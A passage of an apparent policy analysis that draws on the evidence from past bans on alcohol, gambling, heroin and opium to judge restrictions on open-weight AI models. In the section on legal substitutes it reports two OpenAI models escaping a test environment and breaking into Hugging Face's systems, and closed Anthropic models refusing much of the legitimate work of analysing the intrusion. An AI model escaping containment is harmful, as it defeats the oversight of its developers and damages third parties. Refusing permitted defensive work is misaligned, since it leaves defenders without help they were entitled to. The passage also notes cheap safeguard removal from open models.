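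Other estimates differ more. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, judged that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it, perhaps because forbidding alcohol made it more attractive. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found evidence of a benefit by studying the years after repeal, when some counties allowed alcohol and others stayed dry. Infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent in the counties that allowed it and by 4.7 per cent in neighbouring dry counties. Comparing counties in the same years removes the effect of nationwide events such as the Depression, though counties that voted for alcohol may have been changing in other ways. The rise in neighbouring dry counties suggests that a local ban protects people less when alcohol is sold across the county line.

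The modest fall in cirrhosis is surprising if alcohol became as expensive as many writers believe. Dills and Miron cite an estimate that its price rose by about 500 per cent, which at ordinary elasticities should have almost eliminated the disease. The price may have risen much less. The usual comparisons ignore general inflation of about 75 per cent, and some drinks became cheaper. Americans could get alcohol on a doctor's prescription, divert it from industry, smuggle it or make it at home. Alternatively, heavy drinkers, who are the most likely to get cirrhosis, may have hardly responded to the price. In that case Prohibition may have reduced moderate drinking by more than the cirrhosis figures imply, while doing less to reduce the drinking that caused most of the harm.

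After Prohibition began, drinking probably fell sharply at first and by perhaps a third in the longer run, but nobody can say with confidence how much of either fall the ban caused. This evidence supports a narrower criticism than the popular one, which is that Prohibition failed because Americans did not stop drinking. Many historians judge Prohibition more favourably than the public does, and Jack Blocker argues in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* that few gaps between scholarship and conventional wisdom are as wide.

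### Norway's slot machines

In the early 2000s, Norwegians could play slot machines in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. More than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 machines, which by 2005 brought in 45 per cent of all gambling revenue. The government stopped the machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed them a year later. According to the Nordic Welfare Centre, the country then had no legal slot machines for a year and a half. After that, the state-owned operator Norsk Tipping introduced about a fifth as many new terminals, which required a personal card and limited how much each player could lose.

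Norwegians could still gamble legally in other ways, so surveys could measure their gambling more reliably than in a country where all gambling was a crime. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) analysed telephone surveys of about 2,000 people a year. The table gives its model's estimates of the average percentage of people who had played each type of game in the previous twelve months.

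| Type of gambling | 2005–07 | 2008–13 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Foreign websites | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Any gambling | 82.1 | 76.3 | 72.7 |

The share of people playing slot machines fell by 17 percentage points, while bingo halls and foreign websites each gained about half a point. Most slot players already played other games too, so these figures cannot show whether they spent more on those. Revenue is a better measure. In 2005 slot machines brought in about 5.3 billion kroner, or 45 per cent of total revenue. By 2008 the total had fallen from 11.7 to 7.9 billion, so revenue from other games had risen by about 1.5 billion, just over a quarter of what the machines had brought in. Some of that rise might have happened without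 the ban, but the total may also leave out money that Norwegians lost on foreign websites.

Calls to the national helpline also fell, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. Surveys of gambling problems are less clear. On one common questionnaire, the share of adults with at least moderate problems fell from 5.5 per cent in 2005 to 3.6 per cent in 2008 and 3.0 per cent in 2013, then rose to 4.5 per cent in 2019. However, the survey methods changed during that period. *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that on a stricter measure 0.7 per cent of people had a gambling problem just before the ban and 0.8 per cent a year later. Those surveys were too small to detect a change of less than about half.

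Studies that followed individual players are more informative. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 former slot players and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems after the machines were removed, but the second interviews took place only about four months into the ban. In 2009 SINTEF interviewed 22 former slot players who had responded to newspaper advertisements for people with gambling problems. Five had stopped gambling before the ban. Of the other 17, nine had stopped or cut down sharply because of it, and eight gambled as much as before or more, mostly on internet slot machines, online poker and bingo. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it suggests that the ban helped people with serious problems less than the fall of more than 90 per cent in slot playing implies.

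Gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark over a similar period, and only a small and shrinking share of Norwegians agreed to answer the telephone surveys. Both facts make it harder to say how much of the decline in overall gambling the ban caused. They cast little doubt on the larger decline in slot playing, which was sudden and nearly total and coincided with the removal of the machines.

### Australia's heroin shortage

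Australia's heroin shortage of 2001 is evidence of what happens when the supply of an already banned drug suddenly shrinks. In January of that year heroin became more expensive, weaker and harder to find. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that opioid overdoses killed 1,116 people aged 15 to 54 in 1999 and 386 in 2001. Deaths stayed near the lower level for the next three years. New hepatitis C cases also fell, although researchers had expected them to rise.

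Some researchers objected that supply had merely returned to normal after a glut in the late 1990s. To test this, Degenhardt and her colleagues searched 17 series of monthly data from New South Wales for common patterns. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, separated the months before January 2001 from those after. A pattern matching the peak of the glut accounted for 8 per cent. They also argued that the glut and the shortage were independent events because the two patterns were uncorrelated, but their method always produces uncorrelated patterns. The sudden change in January 2001 is still clear, whatever level of supply counts as normal.

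*Supply control and harm reduction* drew on a survey of 165 heroin users in Sydney and found that they spent less on heroin even though its price had risen, which means they bought much less of it. That implies a price elasticity beyond −1, a stronger response than most drug studies find. Part of the reason may be that heroin had also become weaker and took longer to find, which could have reduced purchases by more than the higher price alone.

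Many users injected other drugs instead, mainly cocaine in New South Wales and amphetamines or sedatives in Victoria. Deaths from these drugs did not rise enough to cancel the fall in heroin deaths. Moore and Schnepel (2021), in *Opioid Use, Health and Crime*, used records of drug offences to follow individual opioid users for eight years. At first, the switch to other drugs and a rise in crime, including homicides, offset the benefit of fewer overdoses. Most of these harms faded but the reduction in deaths lasted, so a study of only the first few months would have missed most of the benefit. The reduction saved about one in 48 people in the sample.

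The effect on crime is less certain. *Dual-Edged Benefits of Drug Policing*, which compares types of crime and areas over 25 years, estimates that crime rose by 8.4 per cent in the first month of the shortage and was about 23 per cent lower by 2019. The earlier work on Sydney found no lasting effect. The initial rise is easier to attribute to the shortage than the difference in 2019, because areas with many heroin users may have changed for other reasons over those 18 years.

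Researchers also disagree about what caused the shortage. *Evaluating explanations of the Australian 'heroin shortage'* (Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues, 2005) compared explanations using police files, interviews and market data. Most of Australia's heroin came from Myanmar, but bad weather or political change there could not be the main cause, because Vancouver and Hong Kong bought from the same region and had no such shortage. A deliberate attempt by traffickers to raise prices would have needed more discipline than rival criminals usually show. The most likely explanation was a combination of low profits, tighter supply in South-East Asia, and police operations in 1999 and 2000 that caught several important traffickers.

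The police operations were unusually large. Seizures in 2000 amounted to about 30 per cent of the heroin Australians used in a year, compared with about 10 per cent in earlier studies that found little effect from seizures. A few centralised networks shipped heroin in bulk to an isolated country with a fairly small market. Users also had good access to treatment and clean needles, which probably limited the harm when the drug became scarce. Degenhardt, Day and colleagues doubt that most countries could reproduce these conditions.

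### The Taliban's opium bans

The first of the Taliban's two bans on opium poppies, in July 2000, cut Afghan production by 94 per cent and world production in 2001 by two thirds, according to Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues. Yet the countries that bought mainly Afghan heroin had no shortage like Australia's. Stocks seem to have been an important reason. Opium keeps for years, so traders who held two years' worth of sales could keep users normally supplied for two years even if all farming stopped. The Taliban lost power in late 2001, before anyone could see what a longer ban would do.

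The Taliban returned to power in August 2021 and banned opium poppy again in April 2022, when Afghanistan produced about 80 per cent of the world's illicit opium. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) reports United Nations figures showing that farmers planted about 232,000 hectares before the ban and about 10,000 in 2025, a fall of 96 per cent. In 2026 they planted more than 43,000 hectares, and opium production rose from about 300 tonnes to just under 1,500. This was the first significant increase since the ban, but the planted area was still 81 per cent smaller than before the ban.

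The Taliban dispute the latest figures and say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppies during the year, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). But farmers have strong reasons to return to the crop. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) describes farmers who are in debt, have seen other crops fail and have few alternatives. Some growers hide their poppies in cereal fields. A ban that makes opium scarce also tends to raise its price, which increases the reward for breaking the ban.

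The 96 per cent fall in planting was a remarkable result for Afghan enforcement, but it is weak evidence about drug use in Europe because it measures farming in only one country. Stocks could have made up for part of the lost production, as they apparently did in 2001, and farmers elsewhere could have planted more. Afghanistan is no longer the largest opium producer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026).

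The same distinction applies to a release ban on AI models. The number of open-weight models that a country's developers publish each year could drop almost to zero while people keep using older or foreign ones as much as before.

### Why famous failures give no base rate

People who oppose a new ban often cite Prohibition, as opponents of restrictions on open weights do now. Aaron and Musto (1981) open their history of Prohibition by citing a book review that called it a "dreadful example" while arguing against marijuana laws. R Street Institute's *Prohibition worked better than you think* notes that the American Civil Liberties Union has used Prohibition's failure to argue against drug prohibition, and that advocacy groups have used it to argue against alcohol controls.

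However, nobody has a list of past bans that shows how many worked, so there isn't enough evidence to say that bans rarely work. Conspicuous failures such as Prohibition in the United States are well remembered, while a ban that works tends to become an ordinary rule that few people still think of as a ban. Norway's removal of slot machines, for example, is little known abroad.

People can badly misjudge how often bans fail if they remember some outcomes more than others. Suppose governments introduced 100 bans, of which 80 greatly reduced the activity and 20 did not. If people remember half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, they will remember ten failures and four successes, and conclude that about 71 per cent of bans fail when the true figure is 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real failure rate could be higher than people think, but a list of famous cases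 cannot show what it is.

Other kinds of selection make bans look more effective than they are. Governments often act when a problem is at its worst, and some problems would have eased without a ban. Norwegians' spending on slot machines had more than tripled in the four years before 2005, a pace that could hardly have continued. Legislatures may also ban an activity once the public has begun to turn against it, so the ban gets credit for a decline that had already begun, as may have happened with American cirrhosis deaths. Researchers prefer cases with good data and a sudden change, which may be why the Norwegian and Australian cases are so well documented.

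The four cases are therefore no more representative than the famous failures. They do show which circumstances accompanied large or lasting falls, which helps in asking whether the same circumstances apply to AI models.

### What the larger falls had in common

Bans seem to have most reduced activities that were hard to hide. Slot machines made money only where the public could find them, so inspectors could find them too. Poppies were also hard to hide because they grow in open fields. Alcohol was easier to hide because Americans could make and drink it at home. Dills and Miron think the spread of small-scale production would have strained even vigorous enforcement.

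Open-weight models are used both publicly and privately. Companies that host them, like slot machine operators, make money only if strangers can find them, but running a smaller model on one's own computer is at least as private as home brewing.

A few networks brought in much of Australia's heroin, which made the supply easier to disrupt. Few companies can train a leading open-weight model, so the supply of new ones is concentrated too. But traffickers must keep importing heroin to maintain the supply, while people can keep copying a model after a developer publishes it once.

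Public consent made enforcement easier. In SINTEF's follow-up survey, more than half of the 35 people who had once played slot machines every week were pleased that the machines had gone. Many Americans, by contrast, came to regard Prohibition as an intolerable restriction of personal freedom, according to a commission quoted in *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. Developers and companies that rely on open weights would probably resist a ban, and private users who thought it unjust would have little reason to report one another.

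Banning only part of an activity also helped. Norwegians could still bet on horses or play the lottery, and could later use the new terminals. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* concludes that partial prohibitions can bring substantial health benefits with acceptable social harms, even without much enforcement. The closest equivalent for AI would be to restrict only the most dangerous open-weight models and leave weaker ones and closed services available. Most lawful users would then have an alternative, though it would not satisfy a criminal who wanted the specific ability that the government had restricted.

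Finally, how much a ban reduces use can change over time. American drinking fell steeply, then partly recovered as suppliers found ways round the law. Afghan farmers returned to poppies in larger numbers in the fourth year after the ban. A ban on releasing open-weight models might instead have little effect at first and more as the models people had already downloaded became outdated, unless developers abroad kept publishing better ones.

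## What users turn to when a product is banned

After Norway removed its slot machines, some players stopped gambling and others moved to bingo halls or foreign websites. How much harm a ban prevents depends on what people switch to as well as how much less they use the banned product, because a substitute may be safer or far more dangerous than the original.

Suppose each user of a product does harm h a year. After a ban, a share s of users switch to a substitute that does harm h′, and the rest stop. Average harm per former user goes from h to s × h′, so the ban reduces harm only if s is smaller than h/h′. If the substitute is five times as harmful, the ban does not reduce harm once a fifth of users switch. If it is half as harmful, the ban reduces harm even if everyone switches.

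### Two painkillers

Co-proxamol was a common British painkiller that could kill in a fairly small overdose. In 2005 British regulators announced that they would withdraw it in stages. *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning in England and Wales* (Hawton et al., 2009) compared deaths over the next three years with the earlier trend. Doctors prescribed other painkillers instead, but deaths from those drugs did not noticeably rise. The study estimated that the withdrawal prevented about 350 deaths from co-proxamol, most of them suicides.

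Purdue Pharma designed OxyContin to release a strong opioid slowly, but people who misused the pill had learned to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that made this much harder. The drug stayed legal and patients could still take it as prescribed, so the change removed only the form that people misused.

The new pill reached every state at the same time, so there was no state without it to use as a comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore used surveys from before 2010 to rank states by how common OxyContin misuse was. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common, and they did, starting soon after the change. Their estimates imply that the new pill could explain as much as 80 per cent of the threefold rise in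 heroin deaths that followed.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) looked instead for the month when the trends changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010. Heroin deaths began to climb in September, and they grew faster where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. The paper found that combined deaths from heroin and opioids did not fall, because each opioid death that the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. In the notation above, s × h′ roughly equalled h.

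The effects look worse over the longer run. Powell and Pacula (2021) found that the states with the most misuse before 2010 also had larger increases in later deaths from fentanyl and cocaine, which they attribute to new customers expanding the illegal markets. In this kind of comparison, other changes in the same states can look like an effect of the pill, and Mexican heroin was spreading in those years. A pill that is hard to misuse might also stop some people from ever starting, a benefit that takes years to appear. Still, the timing and geography of the deaths fit an effect of the pill, and two teams reached similar results by different methods.

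The two cases differ in what users wanted. Co-proxamol patients wanted pain relief, which safer drugs also provided. People who misused OxyContin wanted the property that Purdue had removed, and heroin was the nearest product that still had it. A firm that uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions is like the co-proxamol patients, since many other models will do, while someone who uses one because it will help with a crime is like the people who misused OxyContin.

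### The iron law of prohibition

In 1986 Richard Cowan, a campaigner for legal marijuana, argued in *National Review* that stricter enforcement leads to harder drugs, which he called the iron law of prohibition. The economist Mark Thornton developed the reasoning in *The Economics of Prohibition* (1991).

A smuggler's costs depend largely on how much he has to carry and hide. A litre of beer contains about 50 millilitres of pure alcohol and a litre of spirits about 400. Suppose legal beer costs $2 a litre and legal spirits $20. Then 50 millilitres of alcohol costs $2 as beer and $2.50 as spirits. If smuggling adds $8 to every litre, the same amount of alcohol costs $10 as beer and $3.50 as spirits, which makes beer nearly three times as expensive as spirits instead of slightly cheaper.

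More generally, let k_w and k_s be the legal prices of a dose in its weak and strong forms, and d_w and d_s the amounts that a ban adds. The strong form becomes relatively cheaper when

d_s / d_w < k_s / k_w.

In the example, the left side is 1/8 and the right side is 1.25. The iron law holds if a ban raises the cost of the strong form by a smaller percentage than the cost of the weak form, and it reverses if the percentage is larger.

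American drinking in the 1920s fits the prediction fairly well. Clark Warburton's *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932) estimates that Americans drank about 70 per cent less beer per head in 1927–30 than in 1911–14, but about 10 per cent more spirits. Thornton reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by about 270 per cent. Inflation affects both prices equally, so beer still became more expensive relative to spirits.

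However, Americans drank about 65 per cent more wine during Prohibition, although wine is far bulkier than spirits for the same amount of alcohol. The law that enforced Prohibition left room for households to ferment fruit juice, and growers could legally send grapes by rail, so nobody had to smuggle the wine. The pressure towards stronger products seems to apply only when a product has to be smuggled.

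Fentanyl, the usual modern example, is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so one kilogram can replace 50. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,100 in 2013 to nearly 74,000 in 2022. Beletsky and Davis (2017), in *Today's fentanyl crisis*, attribute the change to the iron law.

Fentanyl's compactness explains why smugglers would like it, but on its own it can't explain why they switched from heroin when they did. Chemists had known how to make fentanyl since about 1960, and heroin had been illegal in the United States for decades before that, so smugglers could have gained from the switch much earlier. Fentanyl also took hold in the eastern states years before it did in the west, under the same federal drug laws. Pardo and colleagues (2019), in *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids*, put more weight on suppliers' new capabilities, such as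 buying chemicals and finished drugs online. Many users did not ask for fentanyl and did not know they were getting it.

Potency can also rise in a legal market, and it sometimes falls under a ban. After Washington State opened legal cannabis shops, concentrated extracts more than doubled their share of sales in two years, to about 21 per cent, according to Smart and colleagues (2017). When Australia's heroin supply shrank in 2001, street heroin became weaker, probably because dealers were diluting it to make it last. The iron law describes one of several pressures on potency, and that pressure is strongest when goods cross a guarded border.

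### How chemists and lawmakers answered each other

When a law bans substances by name, chemists can get around it by making slightly different ones. Around 1980, dealers in California sold a variant of fentanyl that was not yet on the list. Drug officials added it, and other variants followed. The same thing happened 30 years later with synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the main drug in cannabis. The United States banned five of them in March 2011, and manufacturers soon sold replacements. By the end of 2023, the European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than 950 new psychoactive substances. Some were stronger than the drugs they imitated, and nobody had tested most of them on people before selling them.

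Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. The law lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption, its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a listed drug, and its effect is substantially similar or greater (or the seller presents it that way). The phrase "substantially similar" has been hard to apply. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a case because chemists could not agree whether the drug met the test. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

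Two later kinds of ban avoided case-by-case arguments over whether a new drug was similar enough to a banned one. In 2018 American drug officials banned fentanyl's relatives as a class by describing which changes to the molecule the ban covered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that police encounters with these variants then fell by about 90 per cent. The ban curbed evasion, but deaths from ordinary fentanyl kept rising, and some suppliers moved to nitazenes, strong opioids from a different chemical family. Britain's 2016 ban was broader, covering the supply of nearly any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. High-street shops stopped selling such products openly, but street dealers and prisoners continued to supply them.

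### Legal substitutes for an open-weight model

The legal substitutes depend on what a government bans. If it banned Chinese models, firms could switch to American open-weight models or closed ones. If it banned the release of open-weight models above some level of ability, firms could use closed models or weaker open ones from any country.

American open-weight models are not yet close substitutes for Chinese ones. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by two U.S. House committees on American firms' use of Chinese models. The report found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. This could change quickly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the October release of Beam, the first open-weight model from Reflection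 AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million.

The best closed models are more than capable enough to replace open-weight ones. In testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023 (Mahmood, 2026). The foreword to the House report warns that the lag has shrunk in cybersecurity. A developer in that field found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. That lag is shorter than the seven-month average, but not by enough to show that the gap is closing for good.

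Price is the main obstacle for firms switching to closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost eight to ten times as much as equally capable open ones. At that ratio, a task that now costs the food delivery company DoorDash $5,000 would cost about $40,000 to $50,000 on an equally capable closed model. DoorDash could often pay less by choosing a smaller closed model that is good enough for the task.

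DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It said that replacing one model that engineers had built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company under investigation for relying on Chinese technology has reason to play down its dependence, but its estimate is plausible for tasks such as sorting messages or writing summaries, where a developer can often replace one model with another and check the results.

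Closed models are poor substitutes for some lawful users too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Its staff first asked two closed Anthropic models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The staff then got useful information from a compressed version of a Chinese open-weight model, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Developers of closed models could partly fix this by giving verified defenders a less restricted service. Until they do, a ban would take away a tool that some defenders need in an emergency.

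Criminals may dislike closed models because of their safeguards, which resemble Purdue's reformulated OxyContin in that they block misuse and leave ordinary use alone. People who want the blocked ability then look for a product that still has it, as some OxyContin users did when they switched to heroin. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) mentions researchers who found extremists increasingly turning to models without safeguards, though it gives no numbers. If this comparison is right, open-weight models correspond to heroin, and restricting them is an attempt to cut off a substitute that people seek because closed models became safer. The restriction would work only to the extent that people don't already have the substitute.

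### What firms run, and who can tell

Besides legal substitutes, firms and individuals would have two hidden ones, the copies they already hold and derivative models. Developers make derivative models by retraining, compressing or merging existing weights, or by training on the outputs of existing models. The best evidence so far on how visible such use would be comes from the House investigation, in which the committees examined three companies and asked each for documents and briefings.

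Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and Chairmen Moolenaar and Garbarino quoted the phrase back to the company in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that firms also choose these models because they work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen's July letter to DoorDash adds that firms want to avoid depending on a few closed suppliers.

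Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Investigators usually find a foreign supplier's customers through invoices, contracts and payments, but a firm that downloads free weights and runs them on its own servers leaves none of these. The committees found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading website for open weights. Downloads are weak evidence of use, because an engineer may download a model many times without using it, and a model downloaded once may serve millions of customers.

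Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its popular programming tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it as its own product. Moonshot's role became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere wasn't evading a ban and broke no rule by staying silent, but the case shows that a company with many technically skilled customers could sell a derivative without most of them knowing where it came from. If the law had forbidden the base model, Anysphere would have had more reason to hide it, but also more to lose from being discovered.

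Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, noted that customising released weights takes much less skill and computing power than training a new model. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee contrast these derivatives with the Chinese-made Huawei equipment removed from American phone networks. The removal programme cost $5 billion, but engineers could at least inspect a tower and see whose equipment was on it.

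The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product that buyers could check. It would help honest sellers and their customers, but a seller who wanted to conceal a base model could leave it off, so someone would still have to test whether the list was complete.

### From drug analogues to derivative models

Drug law moved from banning named substances to banning families of related ones, and American defence law has begun to do the same with AI. The defence act for 2026 covers AI from DeepSeek, the investment firm High Flyer and High Flyer's associates, with further companies added through other lists, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The Senate's defence bill for 2027, still a proposal, would name more developers and also cover derivative models. Zhou describes these as models whose weights,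 parameters or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a restricted system through retraining, distillation, compression or merging. Both measures restrict what the Defense Department buys and uses, but not private use.

Nvidia published the model that helped Hugging Face, but made it by compressing weights from Zhipu, a company the Senate bill names. The Defense Department could treat the model as American under a rule that considered only the publisher, but it would almost certainly count as Chinese under the derivative definition.

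| The rule goes by | In drug law | In AI | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A listed substance | A listed developer | Variants, and copies under new names |
| Relation to something listed | Laws on analogues and on fentanyl's relatives | The Senate bill's derivative models | Unrelated products with the same effect |
| Effect | Britain's 2016 law | A test of what a model can do | Abilities that the test fails to bring out |

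The word "substantially" will probably cause as much argument as it did in drug cases, but for a different reason. A chemist can measure a drug's structure from a sample without knowing who made it or how, whereas whether one model derives from another depends on how it was made. Retraining or compressing a model usually leaves many of its weights close to the original's, so an investigator with both files can often show the connection. But a seller who keeps the weights on his own servers does not have to hand over the file, and a model trained only on another's outputs can have entirely different weights. Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* argues that a single country label cannot describe a model's origins, which form a web of datasets, base models and teacher models. If an American laboratory trained a model on a billion documents, and Qwen had written 2 per cent of them, lawyers could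 argue either way about whether the model was substantially derived from Qwen.

The knowledge problem from *McFadden* would also arise here. A contractor who bought Composer 2 before its origin became known would have had no reason to suspect Moonshot's involvement. Procurement law can put the burden on sellers by requiring them to sign a statement about a product's origins, with penalties for lying. The problem would be much harder to solve under a criminal law against private use.

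The Senate bill also lacks the Analogue Act's test of effects. It would cover a weak model that a student had made from Qwen, but not a dangerous one that an unlisted company had trained from scratch. That makes sense if the worry is hidden flaws or Chinese influence, which a derivative might inherit, but much less if the worry is cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a model's abilities matter more than its origin. In that case, suppliers would not need a renamed copy, because they could offer the equivalent of a nitazene, a model from a different family that does the same thing.

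Developers could also make variants that fall just below a numerical threshold. They could stay under the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Evading drug bans was harder, because chemists had to find a new molecule each time the law banned the last one, and they sometimes produced a worse drug by accident.

### Would a ban favour stronger models?

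The iron law depends on bulkier products costing more to smuggle, but a larger file costs almost nothing extra to move in secret. A model with eight billion weights, at one byte each, takes about a minute to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and Kimi K3 takes a little over six hours.

A ban would also make users spend effort finding a trustworthy copy and risk punishment. If these burdens were the same for every banned model, strong models would become cheaper relative to weak ones, as spirits did. But drinkers buy alcohol by quantity, and can get the same amount from weak or strong drinks. Someone who needs a model for a task usually picks one, and considers how much more the strong one costs. If it costs $20,000 a year more to run than the weak one, and the ban adds the equivalent of $500 to each, the difference is still $20,000. The added burden may persuade casual users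 to give up, leaving those with stronger reasons for using a model, but it gives none of them a reason to switch to a more capable one.

However, weaker models are easier to hide. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, and neighbours and electricity companies can't tell what that computer is doing. The cluster that K3 needs is much easier to notice. If a government watched large clusters or required cloud firms to check what customers ran, the ban would add far more to the cost of the strong model than to that of the weak one. The left side of the inequality above could then exceed the right, and private users would move towards weaker models.

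They would also want more ability per gigabyte, the closest thing in AI to potency per unit of bulk. Halving the number of bits in each weight halves the memory a model needs, but usually lowers its quality somewhat. Some designs save computation but little memory. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion weights at each step, but the machine still has to keep all of them available. A ban would therefore increase demand for compression in particular. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make models smaller, so it is hard to say how much more compression a ban would cause.

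A substitute can be worse without being stronger. A hosting ban could push some users from screened services to private copies, whose built-in safeguards they could remove. Removing them from Zhipu's newest model could cost only a few thousand dollars, according to the foreword to the House report. Public safety would not change if a firm that summarises support calls made this switch. It could change if the switch were made by careless or opportunistic criminals who now use a hosted model because it is convenient, and whom the host might have caught. Some would give up when the hosted service closed, and others would learn to run a model themselves. By the substitution formula, if a private copy let them do three times as much damage, the ban would increase the total damage once more than a third of them learned.

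## How betting moved offshore, and what brought some of it back

For more than a century, gambling firms banned at home have got permission to operate from countries with friendlier laws, then served their old customers from there and found ways to get their money across the border. The home government then tries to cut whatever still connects the firm to its customers, such as the post, the banks, the web address or the staff who travel. Suppliers of open-weight models could do the same, but the government would have fewer connections to cut because anyone can download the models free.

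### A lottery that depended on the post

By 1878 the Louisiana Lottery was the last legal lottery in the United States, and more than 90 per cent of its revenue came from other states, according to LSU Libraries' *Topic Guide to Louisiana Lottery (1868-1895)*. Most of those states had banned lotteries but could not stop tickets arriving by post. The Postmaster General estimated that the lottery accounted for 45 per cent of the mail in New Orleans, according to American Heritage's *Running the long-lived Louisiana Lottery was as certain a moneymaker* (1994).

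Congress banned lottery tickets and advertisements from the mail in September 1890. The company's income fell by 90 per cent, according to 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Lottery*. That is close to the share it had earned outside Louisiana, so it probably lost most of its distant customers and kept the local ones. For every drawing, the company had to send out tickets, collect payment, announce the numbers and pay the winners, and it did much of this through a single government-run postal service. The post was a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few participants that controlling them affects the whole market.

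Louisiana's voters refused to extend the company's charter in 1892, and about two years later it moved to Honduras. The State Department knew of the plan in advance. In a letter of March 1894, *Mr. Adee to Mr. Pringle*, Acting Secretary of State Alvey Adee asked an American diplomat to tell Honduras about the company's plans and American lottery law.

After the lottery moved offshore and became the Honduras National Lottery, it still did most of its business in the United States and printed its tickets in Delaware, according to Widener Law Library's *‘Pernicious and destructive’ or ‘tax on the willing’*. Lottery sellers could avoid the post by using private delivery companies, so in 1895 Congress banned bringing tickets into the country or carrying them between states by any means. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in *Champion v. Ames* (1903), a case about foreign lottery tickets that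 the Wells Fargo express company had carried from Texas to California. In 1907, 32 people connected with the Honduras lottery pleaded guilty and paid $284,000 in fines, and the lottery closed.

The mail ban therefore quickly eliminated most of the company's revenue, but eliminating the rest took another 17 years. These figures cover only one company, and some of its customers may have switched to the illegal lotteries that local operators ran in many American cities.

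### Antigua takes the United States to the WTO

The internet removed the need to deliver a ticket. In the 1990s Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, began licensing companies that took bets from abroad by telephone and online. Many of the customers and some of the founders were American. One founder, Jay Cohen, had left a job in San Francisco to help start the World Sports Exchange in Antigua. He returned to the United States to fight criminal charges, and in 2000 a jury convicted him under the Wire Act, a 1961 law against taking sports bets across state or national borders by wire. His Antiguan licence was no defence because the bettors were in New York. He was sentenced to 21 months in prison.

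Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. It said its industry had shrunk from 119 licensed operators with about 3,000 employees in 1999 to 28 operators with fewer than 500, and blamed American pressure. Some of the firms had probably moved to rival jurisdictions, so these figures do not show that Americans were betting less.

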